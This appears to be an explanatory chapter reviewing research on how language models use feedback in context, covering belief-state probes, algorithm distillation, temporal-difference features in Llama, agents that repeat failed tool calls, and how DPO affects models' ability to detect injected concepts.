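To test whether transformers use the factored form, the researchers trained four-layer models on eight-token sequences from pairs of artificial agents. Each token recorded one action from each agent. In the main pair, $T$ was a three-state agent and $U$ was a two-state agent, as in the count above. The symbol an agent received determined which of several sets of probabilities it used for its next move, so the agents influenced each other.

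The researchers then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, to estimate the correct belief about each agent. They fitted it on 80% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. After 50,000 training steps, the fit ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.992 for both agents.

That number looks a little less striking given that a probe on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83 when the researchers swapped the agents' roles. A network with random weights still passes on the current token and its position, which probably determine much of the belief in such short sequences. The change during training is more informative, with the probe's error falling by a factor of 40 to 280. Probes for beliefs taken from unrelated sequences failed throughout.

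A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the beliefs. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the corresponding part of the residual stream, leaving the other agent's belief unchanged. Then they compared the model's output with the correct prediction for that mixed pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and the target. When they moved the belief only part of the way towards the new one, the output was close to the correct prediction for the intermediate belief. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised outputs for particular beliefs.

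The edits did not work for every process. With a different two-state agent in the loop, they closed 74% and 90% of the gap in one arrangement. In the other arrangement, they closed 69% for one agent but moved its partner's output further from the target (−41%). The researchers have no explanation for this. The edits were made to the residual stream after the last layer, where only a final normalisation and the conversion to token probabilities remain, so they show that the model's output depends on the beliefs, but not how the earlier layers compute those beliefs from the conversation.

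In the telephone experiments with three or more agents, the number of independent directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream was within one of the factored prediction. Joint beliefs would have required 19, 52 and 124 directions for three, four and five agents, between 2.5 and 11 times as many. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that transformers learn the more compact factored form without help, but it comes from small models trained directly on synthetic loops whose hidden states the researchers knew in advance. *Beliefs in feedback* proposes looking for such beliefs in pretrained language models next. For those models it can cite only looser findings, such as a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used the activity of attention heads to read the beliefs of a story's protagonist and of an all-seeing observer.

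### When part of the exchange is missing

A predictor can keep separate beliefs about the customer and the assistant only if the log includes both sides' messages. Suppose the log stores only the assistant's messages, and it shows a long answer followed by a short one. The customer may have complained and the assistant adapted, or this may be one of the 20% of cases in which any assistant sends a short reply. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the chance that the customer wanted brevity is now 53% if the assistant adapts and 30% if it follows a script. A perfect predictor therefore has to track a probability for each combination of customer and assistant types, rather than one for each party.

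*Beliefs in feedback* calls this *coarse-graining* and tests it with pairs of five-state agents. An observer who sees both streams needs about 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in the correct beliefs. An observer who sees only one stream receives less information but needs about 22. The researchers trained 15 transformers, three for each of five randomly drawn pairs of agents. On average, the models with both streams used 16 dimensions and the models with one stream used 27 or 28. In all ten comparisons within a pair, the one-stream model used more dimensions. The difference appeared at the 95% and 99% thresholds but not at 80%. At the 95% threshold, 14 of the 15 models used more dimensions than the theory requires and one used fewer, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the belief.

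Real records often have gaps of this kind. A customer may phone between two messages, or an agent may see the customer's account history, which the transcript doesn't include. The prediction view still implies that a good model tracks whatever helps it predict the text, but there is less reason to expect cleanly separate representations of the customer and the assistant.

### Records of trial and reward

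So far the agents' habits have been fixed, and the observer only has to infer them. In many records of feedback, however, one party improves. *Reinforcement learning* gives very clean examples. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. An algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the rewards increase. A file of all the episodes, in order from first to last, is a long feedback pattern with rewards in place of complaints.

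Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers on such files. They ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved each complete history. Then they trained a single transformer to predict every action from what had come before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t\mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\right)$$

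Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards before step $t$. Only the actions count toward the loss, as when a loss mask restricts training to the assistant's turns.

The researchers then gave the transformer new tasks and kept its weights fixed. In one, it had to find an invisible square on a grid. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations had appeared in training. The transformer did badly at first, but improved from episode to episode until its performance was close to the best possible. On the grid tasks, it eventually matched a method that had practised directly on the environment for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze, it came within 13% of that method.

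A control model had the same architecture but learned only from episodes by fully trained experts. Both models were good imitators, but the control had no records of improvement to imitate, and it mostly failed to improve. When the researchers gave both models episodes from a half-trained agent to start from, the control roughly maintained that agent's level, while the model trained on full histories improved to near-optimal play.

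The context also had to be long enough to contain some improvement. Signs of learning first appeared when it covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. A shorter context included the agent's current behavior but not its earlier, worse performance.

### Why the order of episodes matters

Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 20%, then 50%, then 80% of its episodes over three stages of its history. A model that has read the first two stages in order must predict the actions of a better agent than any in its context, which it can do only by continuing the improvement. Shuffling the stages makes the 20% and 80% stages equally likely to follow the 50% stage, so the best prediction is a blend of the two. Reversing them means the model must get worse to achieve low loss. The model would predict equally faithfully in all three cases, but it would improve only when the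 stages are in their original order.

*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) accordingly requires the data to run from the least effective policy to the most effective. For tasks with images, its researchers created that order without any learning, by taking an agent that could already do the task and mixing random errors into its actions, fewer and fewer as the file went on. Performance in such a file improves regardless of the rewards. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions, so it doesn't distinguish a change that feedback caused from one that merely came later. Part of the improvement in a model trained on such artificial histories might therefore come from the passage of time rather than from the rewards. The same could happen with a support log in which second answers are usually better than first ones, whether or not the user complained in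 between.

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) tested what happens when the histories are shuffled at random. Sorting the episodes by total reward to restore some order worked for some tasks. Without ordered histories, conservative Q-learning did best overall among the methods compared, ahead of predicting the record. It estimates the value of actions from the rewards and doesn't depend on imitating a learner's progress.

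Not every form of in-context reinforcement learning needs episodes to be in order. *ReLIC* (2024), a method for simulated robots, shuffles the episodes in the context during training, and its success rate was 3% lower without shuffling. Its researchers think shuffling helps by making the contexts more varied. Algorithm distillation does need order, because the sequence it imitates is its only source of improvement.

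### Later versions of algorithm distillation

Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, extended the method from grids to four simulated robot tasks with longer episodes. They used Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the past and so needs less computation than attention on long sequences. It outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, and the more complex tasks seemed to need longer contexts. To fit more of each history into the context, they kept only one in every $k$ episodes. This makes the improvement from one kept episode to the next larger, but learning becomes unstable if $k$ is too high. They also warn that the performance of some source algorithms drops suddenly during training, and that a model imitating them might reproduce these drops. They chose their source algorithms partly to avoid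 this problem, and did not test whether a model would reproduce the drops.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, connect the method to belief states. They show that a model with the lowest possible loss chooses its actions according to

$$\pi(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_t)\,P(a_t\mid x_t,M)$$

where $x_t$ is the history so far and $M$ ranges over the possible tasks. The first factor, $P(M\mid x_t)$, is a belief state over tasks. The second is what the source algorithm would do at this point if the task were $M$. The model in effect works out which task it faces and imitates a learner on that task.

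The formula also shows why the results are ambiguous. When the tasks come from a small family of similar ones, much of a model's improvement between episodes can come from working out which task it has been given, which is a narrower skill than getting better at something unfamiliar. Laskin and colleagues trained a model to choose between ten levers, with rewards mostly on the odd-numbered ones, then tested it with rewards mostly on the even-numbered ones. It did nearly as well as the source algorithm, so it had learned more than where rewards usually are, although the structure of the problem hadn't changed.

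Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when old feedback no longer fits in a model's context. Their task had 50 pulls on a set of levers, then meaningless steps with no reward, then 50 more pulls on the same levers. A standard model with a short context lost the early results during the interruption and had to explore again. Their model compresses older history into a small set of memory vectors. They trained it with interruptions of 50 steps, and it still matched the source algorithm after interruptions of 100 and 200. A standard model with a context longer than the training histories handled 50 steps but did much worse with the longer interruptions.

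*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. It advises against simply filtering out low-reward episodes when tasks can change partway through, because some of those episodes contain the steps that show earlier information no longer holds. A model can't learn to abandon an outdated approach from training data that has no examples of this.

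All these researchers deliberately collected, ordered or filtered their histories, and chose algorithms that they knew would improve. Their results show that training a model to predict records of improvement can produce a model that improves. They don't show whether ordinary text contains enough such records in a usable order. One way to investigate this is to look inside a model whose training data nobody assembled for reinforcement learning.

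### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They looked for the *temporal-difference error*, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to learn from experience:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

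$Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from action $a$ in state $s$. After the action, the learner receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the action earns no reward, and it leads to a state whose best action has a value of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$ the error is $0+9-2=7$, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the estimate rises to 2.7. The estimate rises despite the lack of reward because the next state has a high value.

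In each episode of the main task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again, and received a reward only after the second choice. The prompt asked it to maximise reward. It played 100 separate games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

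The researchers then fitted three simple models to Llama's choices. A lower score means a better fit:

| Model of Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, which counts future rewards | 2,729 |
| The same, counting immediate rewards only | 2,864 |
| Repeating earlier choices in the same state | 5,745 |

The repetition model fitted worse than random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama was only copying the choices already in its prompt. However, Demircan and colleagues note that language models tend to repeat themselves, and they suggest adding this tendency to the Q-learning model.

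The researchers also trained *sparse autoencoders* on Llama's internal activity. These networks rebuild a residual stream vector from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. It rose sharply when a reward was unexpected or when a move led to an unexpected state. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and it may overstate the relationship because the researchers picked the best match among many features. The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting the feature to zero significantly lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's, but that feature may have had little influence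 on them anyway.

In another task, closer to reading a transcript, Llama read the records of Q-learning agents navigating a 5-by-5 grid and had to predict their next moves. Its predictions improved as the records went on. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves unchanged, so Llama was using the rewards as well as the moves, as the prediction view requires. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error also made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off control features in the same blocks hardly affected them.

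The last task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 named places in three tightly connected groups and predicted the next place. A learner can use temporal-difference errors to estimate which places it will visit in the longer run. Llama's features matched those errors (a correlation of 0.60) much better than they matched simple surprise at the next place (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, a substantial loss because accuracy can't get very high on a random walk.

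Demircan and colleagues attribute these features to next-token prediction and suggest that temporal-difference learning helps a model build more general representations of a task. They did not trace the features back to training data, so the features could come as much from textbooks and program code as from records of people responding to feedback. The circuit that computes the error is also unknown, and they ask whether induction heads might contribute to it. Their autoencoders were specific to each task, and they studied one family of models. The feedback in their experiments was a number with a fixed meaning, whereas a customer who writes "far too long" gives no score, and a model has to infer how unhappy she is and what would satisfy her.

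## The view that models copy the wording of feedback, not its function

Llama's use of rewards shows that a model can act on feedback in its context, but the copying view holds that models often copy nearby wording and miss what the feedback was for. A good test is to show a model a command that failed, along with the error message. The model will avoid the command if it acts on the message, but will tend to write it again if it is copying.

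This happens often with *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a file system. The software around the model, called the *harness*, writes each call and the tool's response into the transcript, then prompts the model for the next call. After a call fails, the transcript contains both its exact text and a message that it didn't work. Esmail Gumaan, a researcher at the University of Passau, measured the effect of each in *Feedback That Backfires*.

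### Corrective gain

Let $\ell_{\text{before}}$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the failed call before the attempt, and $\ell_{\text{error}}$ the same figure once the transcript contains the call and its error message. The *corrective gain* is

$$G=\ell_{\text{before}}-\ell_{\text{error}}$$

$G$ is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely, as the harness's designers intend, and negative if it makes the call more likely. The logarithms are natural, so $G$ is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

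Gumaan also scored the same call after a neutral response, which read "Call recorded." This gives a third figure, $\ell_{\text{neutral}}$, and splits the change into two terms:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}}=\ell_{\text{neutral}}-\ell_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}}=\ell_{\text{error}}-\ell_{\text{neutral}}$$

The *surface-form term*, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, is the effect of having the call in the transcript at all. The *semantic term*, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$, is the further effect of saying that the call failed. The two terms add up to $-G$.

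For example, the correct call `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` looks up a colleague. The failed version is `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the error is that the tool has no argument called `contact_name`. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, the two terms averaged 11.67 and 2.24 nats on tool calls. If this call had those average values and an initial log-probability of −20 (an invented figure), the results would be:

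| Transcript so far | Log-probability of the failed call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | −20.0 | 0.0000002% |
| The call and "Call recorded." | −8.3 | 0.02% |
| The call and the error message | −6.1 | 0.2% |

$G$ is about −13.9, and the error message has made a repeat about a million times more likely than the neutral response did. The probability is still tiny, so a large negative $G$ doesn't mean that the model will repeat the call.

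### Tool calls and program repair

Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. One task used a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed tool call was a correct call with a fixed type of mistake added, such as a missing argument or a misspelt tool name, so every model saw the same errors. In the other task, three of the models had to repair short Python programs from the public MBPP dataset, each with one deliberate mistake. The Python interpreter supplied the error messages.

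The corrective gain was negative for every model on both tasks. On tool calls it averaged −17.38 nats. Per token it was about −1.03 nats on both tasks, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before the attempt.

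That 19% comes almost entirely from one family of models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, and the other three on 3%, 0% and 0%. However, the failed call's share of probability rose in all six models, by between 0.24 and 0.73.

The surface form accounted for 83% of the effect. The semantic term was slightly positive on tool calls, perhaps because the error message has to repeat the names of the tool and the argument. It was slightly negative on program repair, so the interpreter's messages did discourage repetition, but the surface-form term was typically about 61 times as large.

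Copying might simply raise the probability of anything that resembles the transcript. The correct call became more likely by 4.30 nats because it shares most of its tokens with the failed call, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more.

### Changing the message and removing the call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, clearer error messages did not measurably reduce repeats of failed calls, which suggests that the models had not merely misunderstood the errors. A longer message that named the right argument changed the failed call's log-probability by −0.20 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed it by +0.07. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised it by 0.71 nats.

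Replacing the call with a description worked much better. The harness wrote roughly that an attempt to use `find_contact` had failed because of an unrecognised argument name. This removed 76% of the effect, and greedy repeats fell to 0% for five models and 2% for the sixth. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the text of the call rather than from explaining the error.

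Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with greedy decoding:

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 33% |
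| Kept both, but blocked the failed text from the output | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed call made repetition worse because it restored the transcript that had led to that call. With greedy decoding, the same transcript produces the same call, while random sampling could have produced a different one. The agent couldn't have been copying the failed call, because the call was no longer in the transcript. Getting stuck in a loop therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is copying.

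Fewer repeats didn't lead to more solved tasks. According to one passage in the paper, success rose with descriptions, but the table shows a fall from 42% to 33%, a difference of two tasks.

One run shows the copying especially well. The model tried to save a converted distance to a file, got an error, and wrote the same faulty call four more times. When the harness blocked that text, the model added pieces of the error message to the faulty call as an extra argument, without fixing the mistake.

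### Retries in contaminated contexts

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the failed attempt from the context before a retry, which is the treatment that did worst in Gumaan's test. Yang models a task as $T$ steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and a higher probability, $\varepsilon_1$, once a failed attempt is in the context. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

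$$p_0+(1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right],\qquad p_i=(1-\varepsilon_i)^T.$$

To estimate the error rates, Yang used published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on a set of real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculated that a failed attempt makes later steps 7.1 times as likely to fail.

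This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang's formula matches the data almost exactly because Yang chose $p_1$ to reproduce the single figure being explained. Two other agents started every retry afresh, and their results fell even further below what independent attempts would achieve. One solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, since an agent is likely to fail a hard problem on every attempt. The same explanation could account for much of Verdent's shortfall.

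### Repetition that reinforces itself

Language models also repeat themselves when there is no feedback. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found that each copy of a sentence in the context makes another copy more likely, and that the effect is stronger for sentences that were already probable. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that the effect appeared in every model tested, including OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and that repeating one token was enough to start it.

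Gumaan's tool calls fit this pattern. A second failure of the same call made another repeat 3.33 nats more likely than after one failure, and a third made it 4.03 nats more likely, even though each failure came with its own error message.

Induction heads are an obvious candidate for the mechanism, but Gumaan did not examine the models' internals. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition, so two models that repeat the same text may do so for different reasons.

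### Mistakes the model would have made itself

The original study created its failed calls through fixed alterations, and a model might never have written them. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) found that this difference matters a great deal. Eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters chose moves in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With altered or random moves, the corrective gain averaged −1.38 nats per token, nearly all of it from the surface form. But the gain was clearly negative for only four of the eight models. For Llama-3.2-1B it was clearly positive, so the record made failed moves less likely, as intended.

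When the failed move was one that the model itself had ranked among its top three, the average gain was +1.34. An unplanned analysis grouped the moves by their probability before the attempt and measured how often greedy decoding produced them:

| Probability before the attempt | Before the attempt | After the move and failure message | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
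| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing down a move made it more likely if it had been unlikely and less likely if it had been likely. A neutral acknowledgement had nearly the same effect as the failure message, so the drop in probability for likely moves is not good evidence that the models understood that the move had failed.

This limits what the original result can show about agents. In normal use, an agent's failed call is one it was likely to write, whereas the altered calls mostly test whether a record can lead the model to make a mistake it would not otherwise have made. Gumaan acknowledges this but has not repeated the analysis on tool calls.

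### Larger models

The surface-form term shrinks as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family it was 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters, 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while the semantic term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A line through the results for all six models reaches zero corrective gain at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against using it as a forecast.

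Both papers are preprints by a single author. The study of games reproduced the original tool-call figure for one model but used the same scoring code, so this was not an independent replication. A planned test at 7 billion parameters did not take place.

Other researchers have found related effects in much larger models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

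Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. They suggest that reinforcement learning may also have made these models less inclined to continue whatever is in the context. The experiment shows that mistakes can spread through a transcript, but it doesn't show how large models respond when told about their mistakes, because it included no error messages.

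*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 proprietary and open models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Feedback did not eliminate the effect. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist feedback even when the feedback's writer has nearly complete correct answers.

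*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini-3-Flash also often reissue a failed call unchanged. On two sets of questions, agents that planned step by step repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks, while planning further ahead reduced this to 1.9% and 5.9%. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, the median model responded to only 32.9% of error signals. Neither result shows whether the models were copying or just failed to find a better call.

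There is also good evidence that models use the information in feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comment. On 2,000 artificial cases, a large model's success rate rose from 86.3% without the comment to 95.6% with it, and a small model's rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. Copying alone does not easily explain these gains, because the model has to change its answer in the way the comment requires. A user's comment can also contain information that the model could not work out itself, whereas many error messages only indicate that a call was rejected.

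### Where the copying comes from

Gumaan's tool-call study measures how finished models respond to text in their context. It does not vary their training data, so it can't show which data produced the copying. The study of games gets a little closer by following OLMo 2 1B, a public model whose developers released a version from each stage of training:

| Stage of training | Corrective gain per token | Surface-form term | Semantic term |
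|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | −0.52 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| After SFT and then DPO | −0.12 | −0.23 | +0.35 |

The effect was present after pretraining, before any instruction tuning. SFT changed the gain little. The largest improvement came with DPO, after which the gain was indistinguishable from zero. DPO reduced the copying but didn't make the failure message work better. Compared with a neutral acknowledgement, the message now pushed the model towards the failed move. Gumaan notes that one series of models can't show whether the method or the particular pairs of answers caused the change.

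Pretraining on ordinary text is therefore enough to produce the effect, at least in this model. It is unclear whether the cause is general repetition, which also produces induction heads, or records of people or programs retrying a failed command unchanged.

The second possibility would fit the prediction view. People do rerun commands that have just failed, and a transcript with one mistake in it probably comes from someone who makes mistakes. A perfect predictor would also predict more long answers after a support assistant ignores a complaint about length, and its output can look just like copying.

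Researchers could test the two explanations by training two matching models on tool logs that differ only in what follows an error. One set of logs would repeat the failed call, and the other would correct it. If models learn what usually follows an error, the semantic term should become strongly negative after training on the corrected calls. If copying dominates regardless of what the logs contain, the surface-form term should stay large in both models and the error message should still make little difference.

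## The view that comparing good and bad answers builds the circuit

Copying fell most after DPO in the OLMo 2 1B series, though the answers used in training may have caused this rather than the method. According to the comparison view, the method itself matters, because comparing a good answer with a bad one builds some circuits that ordinary next-token training on the same texts would not. The best evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same pairs of answers with several losses. They tested an unusual ability, noticing that a researcher had tampered with the model's internal activations.

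### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called *concept injection* on Anthropic's Claude models. A researcher picks a concept, such as bread, and records the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average for a set of unrelated words leaves a vector that roughly represents bread. The researcher then adds this vector to the residual stream while the model works on a different prompt:

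$$v_c=h_c^{(L)}-\bar h^{(L)},\qquad h^{(L)}\leftarrow h^{(L)}+\alpha\,v_c$$

Here $h_c^{(L)}$ is the residual stream at layer $L$ for concept $c$, $\bar h^{(L)}$ is the average for the unrelated words, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

In the new prompt, which doesn't mention bread, the researcher explains that half of the trials will contain an injected "thought" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The *detection rate* is the share of injected trials in which the model claims to notice something. The *false positive rate* is the share of trials without an injection in which it makes the same claim. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on both, so the useful figure is the difference between them.

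Detecting an injected concept is harder to explain than naming it. A bread vector naturally makes the word "bread" more likely, but bread has no connection to the answer "yes". Lindsey notes that the models had never encountered concept injection in training, so whatever mechanism they use to detect it must have developed for another purpose. This makes it a good candidate for a circuit that nobody designed.

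Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts, with almost no false positives. Macar and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 38.2% over 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with no false positives. Gemma's rate ranged from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

### The DPO loss

DPO trains on a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Its loss is

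$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become relative to the reference, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, $m$, is the margin. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows.

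In the router example, $y_w$ is the three steps and $y_l$ is the nine paragraphs. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $m=0$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the three steps about 7 times as likely ($e^2$) and the nine paragraphs about 20 times less likely ($e^{-3}$). Then $m=2+3=5$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47.

SFT on the preferred answer has a simpler loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, with no term for the nine paragraphs. The practical difference is clearest in how each loss changes the weights. For DPO the change is proportional to

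$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Both answers are polite, in English and about routers. SFT pushes the model towards all of these properties along with brevity. In DPO, the pushes towards shared properties largely cancel, leaving mostly the difference between the answers.

### Checkpoints and controlled runs

Macar and colleagues tested released versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from four stages of training: after pretraining, SFT, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The pretrained and SFT versions often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. The SFT version made this claim 11.5 points more often on untouched trials than on injected ones. One likely reason is that injection makes some answers incoherent, and the language model judging the answers counted incoherent ones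 as "no".

The DPO version has a real but weak ability to detect injected concepts. It was the first version with a false positive rate near zero, but its score of +9.8 means that its detection rate was only about 10%. It both detected and correctly named the concept in just 3.5% of injected trials.

The stages also differ in their data, so this comparison alone can't show that the loss caused the difference. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the same warning about its own comparison of stages in OLMo-2-7B. That comparison measured a different ability, recalling information from the context, which improved most during SFT. Out of 400 trials, failures fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

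Macar and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They started from OLMo's SFT version and trained it for one pass on the same 5,000 preference pairs, changing only the loss or the labels:

| Training on the 5,000 pairs | Detection minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT version) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
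| DPO with labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with labels reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

SFT on the preferred answers left the model about where it began, so training on good answers was not enough. The run with shuffled labels used both answers from every pair and the ordinary DPO loss, but chose at random which answer counted as preferred. Its score was indistinguishable from zero, so the texts and the form of the loss were not enough either. Reversing the labels made the model worse than before training, so contrast helped only when the labels consistently favoured the better answer.

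The other runs tested which part of DPO matters. SFT did no better with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and DPO worked almost as well without the reference. DPO's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from keeping the model close to its reference and so protecting an ability that SFT damages. A different contrastive loss also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO's exact formula. It doesn't depend on the SFT stage either, because applying DPO directly to the pretrained model gave +8.4.

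Training on shuffled labels still raised the score from −11.5 to +0.6, nearly half of the 26-point improvement that correct labels produced. Something about training on pairs seems to remove the excess false positives even when the preferences are random, and the correct labels account for the rest of the improvement.

The result also depends on $\beta$. On OLMo, the score was +5.8 at $\beta = 0.01$, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. On the pretrained version of Gemma3-27B, the best DPO run reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's full training includes stages or data that they could not reproduce. Comparing a few thousand pairs of good and bad answers therefore explains only a small part of the ability in the model where it is strongest.

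### The subject matter of the pairs

Macar and colleagues divided the pairs into eight domains: safety, language tasks, instruction following, general questions, code, mathematics, science and multilingual text. The model still scored between +8.3 and +14.2 when they left out any one domain, and between +3.8 (safety) and +14.9 (multilingual) when they trained it on one domain alone. This suggests that the model did not learn to detect injections from a particular pattern in the text, since removing the data that contained the pattern should have removed the ability.

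So no domain was necessary, and every domain was sufficient to produce some effect. The evidence is weakest for safety, where the uncertainty was ±2.7 points. The paper is inconsistent about sufficiency, since every domain is sufficient according to its main text but none is according to its table caption.

The experiment rules out the possibility that one subject is special, but the preferred answers could still share a property across all subjects. For example, they may make fewer unsupported claims than the rejected ones. A model could learn that difference from code as easily as from science, and it would be a pattern in the data that stands out only when the answers are compared. The comparison would still be necessary for learning it, because SFT on the preferred answers alone failed.

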